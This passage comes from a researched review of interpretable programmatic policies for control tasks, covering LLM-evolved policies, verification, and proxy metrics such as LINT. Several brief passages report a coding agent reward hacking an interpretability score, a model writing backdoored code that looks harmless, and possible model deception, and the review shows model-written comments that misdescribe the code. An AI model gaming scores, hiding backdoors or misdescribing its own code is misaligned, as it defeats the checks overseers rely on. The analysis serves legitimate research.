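which grows roughly as the fourth power of *n*. For five regions the limit is 3,900 instructions, although the spiral needs only four rules. This is an upper bound, so it guarantees that an optimal program need not be longer, but it does not show that any map requires a long one.

Shabadi and colleagues leave open whether much smaller programs can finish in close to the fewest possible moves. If a ten-line program took a route only slightly longer than the best one, many users would prefer it to an optimal program of several hundred lines because it would be easier to read.

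An older result gives a stronger reason to expect long policies. A short description can define an enormous task, since 30 yes-or-no variables give more than a billion states. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) shows that the optimal policy for such a task does not always fit into a circuit whose size is polynomial in the size of the description and the number of steps. The proof relies on an assumption about computational complexity that most computer scientists believe.

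This result does not rule out short programs that take a very long time to run. "Try every possible plan and choose the best" is a short policy that anyone can read, but nobody could carry it out by hand for a large task. The result also covers only optimal policies and the hardest tasks, so a particular problem may have a good, compact policy.

### Reading a long program in parts

One argument for long programmatic policies is that programmers work every day on code that no one could hold in their head. They divide it into functions and read only the ones they need. If a thousand-line policy consists of 50 functions of 20 lines each, a reader can study one function and rely on the names of the others.

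Splitting a program into functions works well when each function has an accurate name and people can describe its effect much more briefly than its code. A function that finds the shortest route to a square may contain dozens of lines, but someone reading a call to it only needs to know that it returns the shortest route. Each function also has to be self-contained. If it depends on a variable that five other functions can change, the reader must study those as well.

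There is little direct evidence that dividing a policy into named functions helps readers, and some related evidence suggests it can slow them down. Lage and colleagues compared rules that named a concept with rules that repeated its conditions each time. Readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer with the named version, even though its lines were simpler, and may have lost time looking up the definitions. The test also put named concepts at a disadvantage, because every question introduced a new alien with new rules, so participants had no time to get used to the names. An engineer who works with the same functions for months might benefit from them. Lage and colleagues mention earlier work by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

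Readers who follow a function call also have to remember where to return. Crichton and colleagues compared people who traced a program line by line with people who started from the result and worked backwards. Those who worked backwards made more memory errors when the code had no functions, but both groups made the same number when it did, possibly because everyone then had to jump back and forth.

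Reading a program one part at a time works least well when the parts affect each other through the environment. Suppose one function in a house's control program turns on the heating below 21 degrees, and another opens the windows above 20. Each is sensible and takes seconds to understand, but between 20 and 21 degrees the heating runs with the windows open. Neither function calls the other or shares a variable with it, so someone who checks them separately will find nothing wrong. The number of pairs that could interact in this way grows from 45 with ten functions to 1,225 with 50.

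Good programmers also choose their functions with future readers in mind. A search that keeps whatever raises the reward doesn't take readability into account. Such a search left two loops in the TopOff program that never run, and in a longer policy it could spread one behaviour over several functions or put unrelated behaviours into the same one.

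## Does it matter if a language model wrote the program?

Language models are trained on a huge amount of human code, so the policies they write usually have sensible variable names, a familiar structure and a comment every few lines. On the surface, these policies are much easier to read than the Karel programs produced by random changes. But the methods that use language models to develop policies still select programs by score, as did the search that left nine useless lines in TopOff.

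### Propose, run, score, revise

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, describe a method called MLES. (They are a different group from the Hu and colleagues who worked on job shop scheduling.) MLES keeps a pool of 16 policies, each a Python function with a short summary of its idea, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks one or more policies from the pool, favouring those with high scores.
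2. It sends their code and summaries to a language model. Some requests ask for a completely different policy. Others ask the model to repair or retune an existing one, and include a picture of what the agent did, such as the car's path drawn on a map of the track.
3. The model describes a new policy in a sentence and then writes the code.
4. A simulator runs the code and computes its score. If the new policy is among the best 16, it stays in the pool.

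In each run of their method, MLES, Hu, Tong and colleagues started from a simple policy they supplied and made 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini. They compared the results with neural policies trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method. In Car Racing, the agent drives using a small image of the track from above, and the score is the percentage of the track it covers. On test tracks, MLES policies averaged 96.4, PPO 94.5 and the starting policy 17.6. In Lunar Lander, the agent has to set a spacecraft down on a pad, and a score above 1 means that every landing was safe. MLES policies averaged 0.82, PPO 0.85 and the starting policy 0.65.

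As evidence of interpretability, Hu, Tong and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with a computer science background to review the policies. The students reported that they could understand the code and found the comments particularly helpful. This measures perceived interpretability, since the students were not asked to predict what the car or the lander would do. The researchers also point out that MLES records every ancestor of a policy, so people can trace how it developed.

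*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar loop to Lunar Lander with GPT-4o. The version that gave the model statistics and descriptions of failures worked best. After about 200 requests, it produced a policy with an average reward of 143.6 that succeeded in 70% of episodes. PPO had a higher average reward, 214, but succeeded in 60%. Guo and colleagues evaluated each policy on ten episodes, so if the success rates come from one such set, they differ by one successful landing.

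They argue that the policy is interpretable because it has 59 lines, while the PPO network has about 10,000 parameters. They planned to measure cyclomatic complexity as well, but report only line counts. They also write that the longer search shortened the code from 80 lines to 59, but their table gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search.

The printed policy looks clear, but it is a simplified excerpt. It divides the descent into three phases, and the falling speed at which the main engine fires drops from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.2 as the lander gets lower. It omits special cases for rotation and for legs touching the ground, so someone who learned it perfectly could still be wrong about the real policy near touchdown, when those cases matter most.

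### Comments that the code does not carry out

Hu, Tong and colleagues print their best policies in full, which makes it possible to compare the comments with the code. When the car in Car Racing is moving at a speed of 1 or more, the throttle rule amounts to:

```
throttle = 0
if the steering is sharper than 0.5:
    throttle = 1 - sharpness       # reduce throttle in turns
otherwise:
    throttle = throttle + 0.05     # gradual increase on straights
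```

The function calculates the throttle from scratch at every time step, so the throttle never builds up. On a straight, it is 0.05 at both the first step and the hundredth. The second comment is therefore false of the throttle, though it could be true of the speed, because a small constant throttle may still make the car speed up gradually.

The first comment is more misleading. At a steering value of 0.6, the throttle is 0.4, eight times as high as on a straight. The car gets less throttle in a turn than on a straight only if the steering value is above 0.95. A reader who trusts the two comments would expect turns to get less throttle in general.

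The accompanying description has similar problems. According to the paper, the policy uses the car's speed to adjust the steering. In the code, the steering depends only on the average position of the track in the image, and speed affects only the throttle and the brake. The policy also builds colour filters for grass and kerbs but never uses them. The kerb filter could not have matched anything, because it selects hues of 180 and above, and in the image library the policy uses, hues for this type of image only go up to 179.

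Some comments in the Lunar Lander policy, such as "slightly wider bounds" and "increased sensitivity", describe changes from an earlier version instead of what the code does. According to its summary, the policy lowers the thresholds for firing the engines. But the correction signal needed to fire a side engine rose from 0.05 in the starting policy to 0.15 in the final one. The summary may be right if it compares the policy with its immediate parent, which the paper does not print.

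The thresholds also can't be compared on their own, because the search changed the weights in the signal. For a lander that is tilted but not rotating, the starting policy reacts at an error of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 radians and the final one at 0.15 / 1.6 ≈ 0.094, which is almost the same. For a lander that is rotating but has the right tilt, the starting policy reacts at 0.05 and the final one at 0.15 / 1.2 = 0.125, so the final policy is less sensitive to rotation.

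Two policies are too few to estimate how often such mismatches occur. The mismatches are easy to explain, because the score depends on what the code does, so a false comment doesn't lower it. In MLES, a wrong summary can even influence later policies, since the method includes it in the next request. A comment is therefore the model's unverified explanation of its own code. It may be accurate, but a reader has to check it against the code, which makes it much less convenient.

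### Constants, leftovers and growth

The Car Racing policy counts a pixel as track if its brightness is between 60 and 200, whatever its colour. According to the task description, the track has a brightness of about 102 and the grass about 204, so the grass is only about 4 above the upper limit on a scale of 255. The code includes no explanation for the limit of 200. A reader could easily take it for a rough guess and assume that 210 would also work, but the policy would then count grass as track.

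Searches guided by a score tend to produce programs with many numerical constants. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems in which language models revise programs. The tasks were mathematical problems and programming contests, and none involved control policies. Adjusting constants was the most common type of edit. On the mathematical tasks, the final program typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numerical constants. The contest programs, which were already long at the start, did not grow.

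Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and let an automatic procedure tune only their constants, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. Much of the later progress in those runs could therefore have come from better constants rather than new ideas that a reader could learn from.

Chance also affects what the code contains, so there may be no reason why a particular line is there. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines that an earlier revision had deleted. When Pelleriti and colleagues repeated the requests that had led to 36 breakthroughs, the models almost never wrote the same program again, although the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score.

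Other evidence on growth is mixed. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found that models tend to write more complex code with repeated requests, and that the added complexity sometimes makes the algorithm worse. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) describes the same tendency and adds a control on length, which it credits with better search results and more readable code. In *Combinatorial Optimization for All* (2025), however, language models revised existing optimisation algorithms without making them more complex overall. Average cyclomatic complexity stayed near 7 for most models and fell to 5.6 for one, whose versions performed less well. Growth is therefore common but avoidable, at least by these measures, which do not test whether anyone understands the code.

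### Selecting and checking programs for a steel mill

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) went further than most in checking what a language model had written. In their task, hot steel rolling, a mill squeezes a heated slab between rollers several times until it reaches a target thickness. Before each pass, the policy chooses how much thickness to take off, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes three strategies in words, picks one and writes it as Python. A simulator then runs the program on eight jobs and returns detailed results for the next revision. The best program scored 55.5 on these jobs, compared with 41.0 for a simple handwritten policy.

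Siboni and colleagues recommend keeping several programs instead of one. For each new job, the simulator runs all of them, and the mill uses the one with the best result. On 81 test jobs, the best single program averaged 60.9, and choosing the best of 18 programs for each job raised the average to 65.1. Four programs were enough for 90% of that gain. But people then have to understand four programs instead of one, and they can't tell from the code which one will control a given job.

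The researchers checked the programs with Z3, a solver that either proves that a property holds for every permitted input or finds an input that violates it. For all 174 programs in two collections, Z3 proved that the policy never takes off more than the remaining thickness, never exceeds the mill's limit for one pass and never requests a negative amount. The researchers used random tests for properties that Z3 could not handle. In these tests, 53% of the programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature, which a reader could easily miss.

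The best program passed every safety proof but failed on 5 of 42 new jobs that differed from those used in the search. In plain words, the relevant part of its code is:

```
1  if the remaining thickness can come off in one pass:
2      take it all off and return
3  if the remaining thickness is below the limit for one pass:
4      take off half of it            # conservative
5  otherwise:
6      choose an amount based on grain size
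```

Line 4 never runs while there is thickness left to remove, because line 2 already handles every such case. Siboni and colleagues call the branch dead code. A reader who trusted the comment would believe that the policy approaches its target carefully in two steps.

The failure comes from the first line. In one job, the slab had to go from 100 mm to 2 mm but got stuck at 5.400015 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was just over the limit of 3.4 mm, so the program skipped to line 6 and requested a pass of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores requests below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the program repeated the request until the episode ended. The safety properties did not cover this case, because a policy that does nothing never takes off too much. Siboni and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a program must request at least 1 mm whenever that much remains and the mill allows it.

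An earlier version of the checking tool reported proofs for 63 programs, including the best one, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. The proof for the best program was wrong. With a target of 5 mm, that program takes 2.0 mm off a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm off a 7.05 mm slab. This happened because the tool continued with an outdated value when it could not translate code for Z3. The researchers fixed this, and they now rely on random tests instead of proofs to check that property for all 174 programs.

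### How well people understand model-written code

None of these papers tested whether readers could predict the policies' behaviour, but software engineering researchers have studied how well people understand ordinary code written by language models. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) studied 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant solved one small Java task alone and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five errors in each of the two programs and in a finished solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

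| Program | Errors found | Time per error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chat assistant | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People understood their own code best, code they had requested from a model less well, and code they had never seen least. The biggest drop was between the last two. A language model had also written two of the three unseen programs, and the third came from Apache Commons Lang, an open-source Java library. The drop therefore comes mostly from not having worked on the program and has little to do with who wrote it. One participant found the unseen program easier and credited a human author, but a model had written it.

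An engineer who receives an evolved policy is reading unseen code. They did not follow the 2,000 requests that led to it, and may have specified only the task and the score. The policy may also be longer than the single functions in this experiment.

Eighteen of the 33 participants rated their understanding of their two programs equally. Across all ratings, though, higher ratings were associated with faster error detection, so people's opinions were more informative here than they were about the Karel programs. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially. According to Oertel and colleagues, students in another experiment who built a website with a coding agent later knew less about their own code than those who had used a chatbot.

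*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that beginning students succeeded in only 32.5% of 160 tasks that required them to understand code from a language model. In another 34.4%, they understood what the code was supposed to do but not the code itself. Half of the programs contained bugs, and students failed more often on those. Comments made no significant difference, though the graduate students who reviewed the MLES policies had praised the comments in them. All the programs came from a model, so the experiment can't show whether human code would have been easier to understand.

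### Using an opaque model to write a transparent one

*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes asking a neural network for a program that chooses chess moves or gives medical advice, rather than for the move or the advice itself. If people can understand and verify the program, they don't have to understand the network, just as they can check a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician. They might, for example, be able to establish that a medical program never recommends homeopathy, whatever the input, which no one can do for a language model by trying out questions.

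The author doesn't know whether such a program could exist for every task, including running a company. But the author argues that if no understandable program is possible for a task, attempts to interpret a network that does the task must fail too. This is because if people had a complete and understandable account of how the network does the task, they could write it down as a program.

This argument is convincing for complete interpretations, which the post calls "strong" interpretability, but it doesn't apply to partial ones. Researchers might find the part of a network that detects a certain kind of request without being able to explain the rest, and that could be useful even if no understandable program exists for the whole task. The argument also concerns only whether a program exists, and the author acknowledges that a language model may be unable to write one for everything it can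 do itself.

One commenter doubted that competence can take such a form, because all known examples of intelligence, in brains and in neural networks, come from large, messy collections of heuristics that may be understandable only in very general terms. The author replied that this is probably true to some extent, but nobody knows to what extent, and it would be just as much of a problem for efforts to interpret networks. This reply defends the proposal against its main rival, interpreting networks, but doesn't show that the proposal would work.

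Another commenter asked how anyone could know that the model writing the program was safe. The author answered that in theory this doesn't matter if people can verify the program independently, but in practice the model must at least be willing to write code without hidden backdoors that people would fail to detect. A model can write harmful code that looks harmless, so people can't trust a program just because it looks harmless.

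A third objection was that interesting tasks have many edge cases, and that a stack of ad hoc rules would break on them. Transparency would help people understand each failure afterwards, but it would not make the program more robust than a trained network. The author had no counterexample, but argued that the main weakness of rule-based systems is the labour needed to build them, which language models could supply in large amounts. The steel mill example gives some support to both sides. The best program failed on an edge case by 0.000015 mm, and a network might have handled such a small difference without failing. But because the policy was a program, the researchers could find the exact line responsible and state a rule that would catch the fault.

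The commenters also discussed rules that have no deeper justification. A strong chess program may have to favour some odd feature of a position only because positions with that feature win more often. The post's author saw no problem with this, as long as people can understand the rule itself. People give each other such advice all the time, for instance that it often helps to start a maze from the end.

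That is a reasonable standard for advice, since the person following it can notice when it stops working. A policy applies its rules automatically, so its readers also need to know when those rules fail. The brightness limit in Car Racing is easy to understand, but a reader who knows only that it works on average would not foresee that slightly darker grass could lead the car off the road.

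## Can interpretability be scored without human readers?

Experiments with human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for proxy metrics that a computer can calculate. Bashir and colleagues introduced the LINT score, for which one language model describes a policy and another tries to rebuild it from the description. Kohler and colleagues instead use a policy's running time and size. Both methods can score far more policies than volunteers could read.

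### Describing a policy and rebuilding it

LINT, short for "LLM-based interpretability", rests on the idea that an interpretable policy can be reconstructed from a plain description of what it does. Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, for three separate jobs:

1. The explainer receives the program and a guide to its language, and describes the agent's behaviour in plain words.
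2. The verifier checks the description. If it contains programming jargon or step-by-step instructions for writing the program, the explainer has to produce another.
3. The reconstructor receives the description and the language guide, but not the program, and writes a program to match.

A computer then compares how the original and rebuilt programs behave. The whole procedure runs five times, and the score is the average.

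The verifier is there to stop the description of a neural network from listing every weight, which would let the reconstructor copy them into an identical network that nobody understands.

The main comparison is action agreement, the share of states in which both programs choose the same action. If π is the original policy, π′ the rebuilt one and *S* a set of states that the original encounters, then

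agreement = (1/|*S*|) · Σ 1[π(*s*) = π′(*s*)],

where the sum runs over all states *s* in *S*, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. Programs that agree in 150 of 200 states score 0.75. Bashir and colleagues also compare rewards. They run both programs from the same starting states and average the absolute difference, so 0 is the best result.

For the seven-line Maze program, one description stated that Karel turns right whenever the way to the right is clear, otherwise turns left until the way ahead is clear, then moves forward, and stops at a marker. From this, GPT-4 wrote a program that reads, in plain words:

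```
while this square holds no marker:
    if the square to the right is free:
        turn right
        take one step forward
    otherwise, if the way ahead is free:
        take one step forward
    otherwise:
        turn left
```

Unlike the original, this program checks the square to the right again after every left turn. The wall that was ahead of Karel is then on its right, so the two programs behave identically, and this attempt scored 1. Other attempts scored lower, and the Maze program averaged 0.63.

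### Adding useless code

To test LINT, Bashir and colleagues needed programs that differed in interpretability. They added useless lines to 20 MicroRTS policies and five Karel programs, assuming that more useless lines make a program less interpretable.

| Programs | Measure | Original | Light padding | Heavy padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroRTS | Action agreement | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| MicroRTS | Difference in reward | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
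| Karel | Action agreement | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Karel | Difference in reward | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

Agreement fell with each addition, as they had predicted. In Karel, light padding meant only two or three extra lines.

The numbers are hard to interpret because two MicroRTS policies can share many actions, such as having workers gather resources, without sharing a strategy. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) measured how much agreement to expect without any description. A different policy picked at random from the same pool matched 73% of the original's actions, and a policy developed for another map matched 56%. Rebuilt policies matched 94%, but heavily padded ones matched only 73%, no better than the random pick.

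The earlier version kept the best of five attempts instead of averaging them, and it sampled the policies differently, so the later score of 0.72 isn't necessarily as bad as a random pick. But it doesn't mean the descriptions conveyed 72% of each policy. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, as in the 2023 paper, an average reward difference of 0.88 means the rebuilt policies often got a different result.

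The Karel average of 0.33 combines very unequal scores. StairClimber scored 0.93 and Maze 0.63, while FourCorners, Seeder and TopOff all scored below 0.05. Those three scores were already close to zero, so more than nine tenths of the average's fall from 0.33 to 0.09 must have come from StairClimber and Maze.

The low scores are also suspicious. In TopOff, Karel takes 11 steps forward and puts down at most ten markers. A program that only stepped forward would match more than half of those actions, yet the rebuilt programs matched about 5%. The instructions given to GPT-4 include warnings about misplaced spaces and other common syntax errors in Karel's language, so some rebuilt programs may not have run at all. If that explains the low scores, LINT partly measures how well GPT-4 writes an unfamiliar language.

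Bashir and colleagues also tried ten small C programs, for tasks such as computing factorials and sorting. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary versions and none of the obfuscated ones, which had won prizes in a contest for unreadable code. Line counts would have been misleading here, because in the three pairs for which they print counts, the ordinary programs have 11 to 18 lines and the obfuscated ones 4 to 9. But these are textbook tasks, so a model that learns from the description that a program computes factorials can write another from memory. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the description explained how the program works.

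### Agreement with human readers

Bashir and colleagues then compared LINT with the answers of the people who had rated the programs and matched them to videos. They also tried a simpler method, asking GPT-4 to rate each program's interpretability from 0 to 1. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Score | Karel, ratings | Karel, right video | MicroRTS, ratings | MicroRTS, right video |
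|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINT | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4's own rating | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.07 |

GPT-4's interpretability ratings were useless, and it even rated the padded version of each MicroRTS program above the original. Describing a program and rebuilding it from the description worked better, perhaps because the rebuilt program can be run to check whether it chooses the right actions, and a rating has no such check.

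LINT's correlations with the video choices, 0.20 in Karel and 0.13 in MicroRTS, look weak partly because each answer is only right or wrong. On the published percentages, even a perfect metric that gave every program the exact share of readers who chose the right video would have correlated with the individual answers at only about 0.31 in Karel and 0.15 in MicroRTS, so LINT's results are respectable.

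A more serious problem is that the study used only five Karel programs and four MicroRTS programs, two of which were padded copies of the others. Bashir and colleagues report that all four of LINT's correlations are statistically significant, but the calculation treats each reader's answer as a separate piece of evidence. Adding readers would make the result more precise for these nine programs, but it wouldn't show how well LINT would do on other programs.

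LINT also failed to single out TopOff, the program that misled readers most. It gave FourCorners and Seeder almost the same score. Bashir and colleagues conclude that LINT can separate programs only when they differ greatly in interpretability.

### High scores for poor descriptions

A policy can get a high LINT score even if its description would not help a person much. The description of the Maze program avoids jargon, but it follows the code almost line by line. It doesn't mention that Karel follows a wall, or that Karel will circle forever on open ground, so a reader would still have to work out both. The instructions to GPT-4 encourage this kind of paraphrase by requiring a description from which another model can rewrite the program and, for MicroRTS, by requiring the numbers and the priority of each action.

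A description can mislead people without lowering the score. One MicroRTS policy contains the instruction `build(Barracks, EnemyDir, 1)`, which tells a worker to build a barracks on the side of the worker that faces the enemy. GPT-4 described this as establishing a forward base closer to enemy territory. A person would probably imagine soldiers training far from home. The reconstructor, which had the same language guide, turned the phrase back into the original instruction, and the rebuilt policy behaved exactly like the original. Mistakes can cancel out this way when the same model writes and reads the description.

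Numerical policies raise a different problem, because their scores would depend mostly on whether the verifier allows long lists of numbers. The Mountain Car policy, for example, has three formulas and nine constants. If the description lists the constants, any competent programmer can rebuild the policy perfectly. If it says only that the agent usually pushes the way the car is moving, the rebuilt policy will choose some wrong actions. Bashir and colleagues expect oblique trees to get low LINT scores.

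They also warn against using LINT as a target for a search. The explainer might then ignore its instructions and produce text that the reconstructor can use but people can't understand.

No one appears to have published a rerun of LINT with newer models, so all these results depend on GPT-4. A newer model would probably make fewer syntax errors in Karel's language, so the scores could rise without the programs becoming clearer to people.

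### Timing a policy and measuring its code

Kohler and colleagues avoid language models, which they consider too inefficient for large experiments. They describe LINT as a measure of perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model, but LINT compares behaviour. They took trained neural agents from a public collection and distilled them into linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. By varying the sizes and training methods, they produced about 40,000 policies, about 35,000 of them for small control tasks such as CartPole and Mountain Car.

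The time a computer needs to choose one action serves as a proxy for the simulatability of a single step, and the size of the code in bytes serves as a proxy for the simulatability of the whole policy.

Before measuring anything, they "unfold" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python that carries out one operation after another, like the three Mountain Car formulas. Unfolding is necessary because policies that called a library had almost the same measurements whether they had few parameters or many. After unfolding, larger policies took longer to run and more space to store.

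Trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by time, but a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. The best compromise between interpretability and reward was a small network in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, where the state has 180 variables. The scores also had some practical value for networks, because faster and smaller ones took less time to verify formally.

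Kohler and colleagues validated their results without new readers by comparing them with earlier user studies, which had found that people understand decision trees better than equation-based models and that model size matters. The timings agree with these findings. Where size favoured networks, they cite Lipton's argument that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree. They could therefore have found support for either ranking, so the agreement is weak evidence that the scores reflect human understanding.

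We should expect a computer's effort to differ from a person's. A processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 about as fast as it compares two numbers, but a person needs much longer for the multiplication. Shortening `velocity` to `v` makes a program smaller but, if anything, harder to read. The two loops in TopOff that never run add almost nothing to a computer's work, but they are what makes the program confusing.

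*ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which people receive a policy and selected states from Atari games and work out the agent's action by hand. It credits the procedure to Kohler and colleagues, although they used computers instead of people. Giving people the same task with a few hundred of the 40,000 policies would be a fairly simple and direct way to check whether people follow the policies that run faster more accurately.

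### When a model can answer without the explanation

Another way to replace human readers, called automated simulatability, is to give a language model an explanation of a system and ask it to predict what the system will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text classifiers, which assign a label to a piece of writing, such as a profession to a short biography or an emotion to a comment.

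They chose the test texts so that the classifier had labelled half of them correctly and half wrongly. A language model that always gave the correct label would therefore match the classifier half the time and score 0.5. Yet models that received only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a model that matched all of the classifier's correct answers would have to match 40% of its errors to reach that score:

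0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

These models scored 0.7 without receiving any information about the classifier, so a score that high does not by itself show that a model understands it. They probably scored this well because some texts mislead classifiers and language models in the same way.

Explanations improved the predictions only slightly, and their quality often made no difference. In one task, the classifier had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained the label "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another used academic words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that label. Both methods scored 0.712. Explanations helped more when the labels were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance.

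An existing remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the language model has to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They added a sham explanation that only reveals the class name behind each label, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". It explains nothing about how the classifier decides, but it scored higher than every genuine method of the same type.

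The language models in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations. Explanations brought small gains with three of the four models, but not with Llama-3.1-8B.

The figure of 0.7 is weak evidence about programmatic policies. An explanation of a text classifier gives a partial hint, and guessing the obvious label is easier than using the explanation. A program, by contrast, specifies the action exactly, and a capable model can follow it step by step.

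A language model's prior knowledge could still inflate a policy's score. Mountain Car appears in many tutorials, so a model can predict most of a good agent's pushes without reading its program. A fair test therefore needs a control in which the model receives the task but no program. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis included a similar control in 2023. When GPT-4 wrote MicroRTS policies from a description of the map alone, the best of five attempts reproduced the original policy's wins, draws and losses in 42% of matches. With a description of the policy, the figure was 84%, so the descriptions clearly added information in that game.

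Leaks are also possible when a description covertly includes the policy's code. Unlike the sham explanation, which contained no information about the classifier, such a description contains everything about the policy. But it doesn't explain how the code produces behaviour, which is the part people find hard.

### Models that follow code better than people do

Even an automated score without these shortcuts would depend on which model reads the code. Researchers have measured how well language models predict what code does, often with CRUXEval, a collection of 800 Python functions that Gu and colleagues published in 2024. Each function is 3 to 13 lines long, and a model must predict its output for a given input or find an input that produces a given output. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the functions were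 selected so that an undergraduate-level programmer could work them out mentally.

*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) tested three older models with about seven billion parameters each on 200 of the functions. Llama 2 predicted 17.5% of the outputs correctly, CodeLlama 36.5% and DeepSeek-Coder 45.5%. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports 85.0% on the output task for Meta's Code World Model, which Meta trained on records of running programs. Most of the model's errors involved text strings. In a trial for *Codoku* (2026), an agent built on GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 tasks in both directions, each within five minutes. However, such agents can run the code instead of reasoning about it.

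The functions stayed the same while the scores rose from 17.5% to 100%. If these scores measured interpretability, the same code would have gone from obscure to transparent. Training on the right data can also raise scores on unchanged code. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an experiment in which Meta added records of running Python programs to the training data of a model with eight billion parameters. The model's accuracy on CRUXEval outputs rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its success at repairing real software barely changed. Predicting what code does is therefore a fairly specific skill that a model can acquire without getting better at other work with code.

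If interpretability is scored by how well a language model predicts a policy's actions, a model that is too capable would make the score meaningless. An agent that can run Python will correctly predict any deterministic policy that it has the files for, including a neural network with a million weights. Researchers can forbid it to run code, but a strong enough model could still work through thousands of lines of weighted sums that no person would finish. A high score would then show that the model can follow the program, but not whether people can.

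This matters less if models and people find the same code difficult, because researchers could then use a model's difficulties to predict a person's. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* They recorded programmers' brain activity and eye movements as they read clean and confusing code. The programmers tended to show signs of confusion where the code was most surprising to a language model. The approach doesn't require the model to fail, so it might remain useful as models improve. But the study measured confusion, which is not the same as misunderstanding.

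According to *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), clear structure and lower complexity help both people and language models, but formatting that helps people doesn't help models. The paper also notes that some confusing code patterns raise people's error rates by as much as 60%, and that researchers had not systematically tested whether the same patterns affect models.

### If the reader is a model

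A defender of automated scores could reply that it doesn't matter whether people can read a policy, because language models will do most of the reading. Hu and colleagues already used ChatGPT-4.1 to explain their scheduling policy, and report that it could identify which quantities mattered most in the program's conditions. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) argues more generally that researchers have spent decades designing interpretable models for human readers and should now design them for AI agents. In its experiments, a coding agent repeatedly revised statistical models and kept those that a language model could interpret well. The models' interpretability scores correlated strongly with how well agents performed on later tasks that used these models.

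Testing with a language model instead of human readers is convincing for some purposes. If a language model has to find faults in a policy or modify it, that model is the reader that needs to understand the policy. The claim "this model can predict the policy's next action in 95% of states" specifies a reader and a question, and anyone can test it. It is as legitimate as the same claim about second-year students, as long as nobody presents it as evidence about students.

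The case for programs is weaker, however, when the reader is a model with access to a computer. People prefer a short program to a network because they can't do thousands of multiplications in their heads, but such a model can use the computer to do them. It would have to be shown separately that programs are easier for that reader to understand. *Agentic-imodels* also found reward hacking, in which the coding agent raised the interpretability score in ways that defeated the score's purpose. Bashir and colleagues had warned that the same could happen if anyone used LINT as a target.

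Someone who can't follow a policy's code has no independent way to check a model's summary of it, and a false summary can sound as confident as a true one. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest using language models to teach people instead of replacing them. The model would talk with a person, work out what they already understand, and adapt its explanations to that. Kim and colleagues caution that this is less suitable for high-stakes situations where the model may be deceptive. They also expect it to be hard to evaluate because people's responses are part of the method, so researchers would still need human participants.

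## What is a program good for if nobody fully understands it?

Programmatic policies can be useful even if people often fail to predict what they will do. When a program is too complex to follow from beginning to end, engineers can still have a computer prove facts about it, search it for a suspicious variable, run one part on its own, or change a line without retraining the agent. All of this is harder with a neural network, where a single behaviour may depend on thousands of weights.

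### Proving that a paddle never misses

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose decision trees because computers can check them efficiently. Their method, VIPER, distils a trained neural network into a tree and collects training cases the same way NDPS does. It also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, which keeps the tree small. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves) to get a perfect score in Atari Pong, while the same procedure without the weighting needed 7,967.

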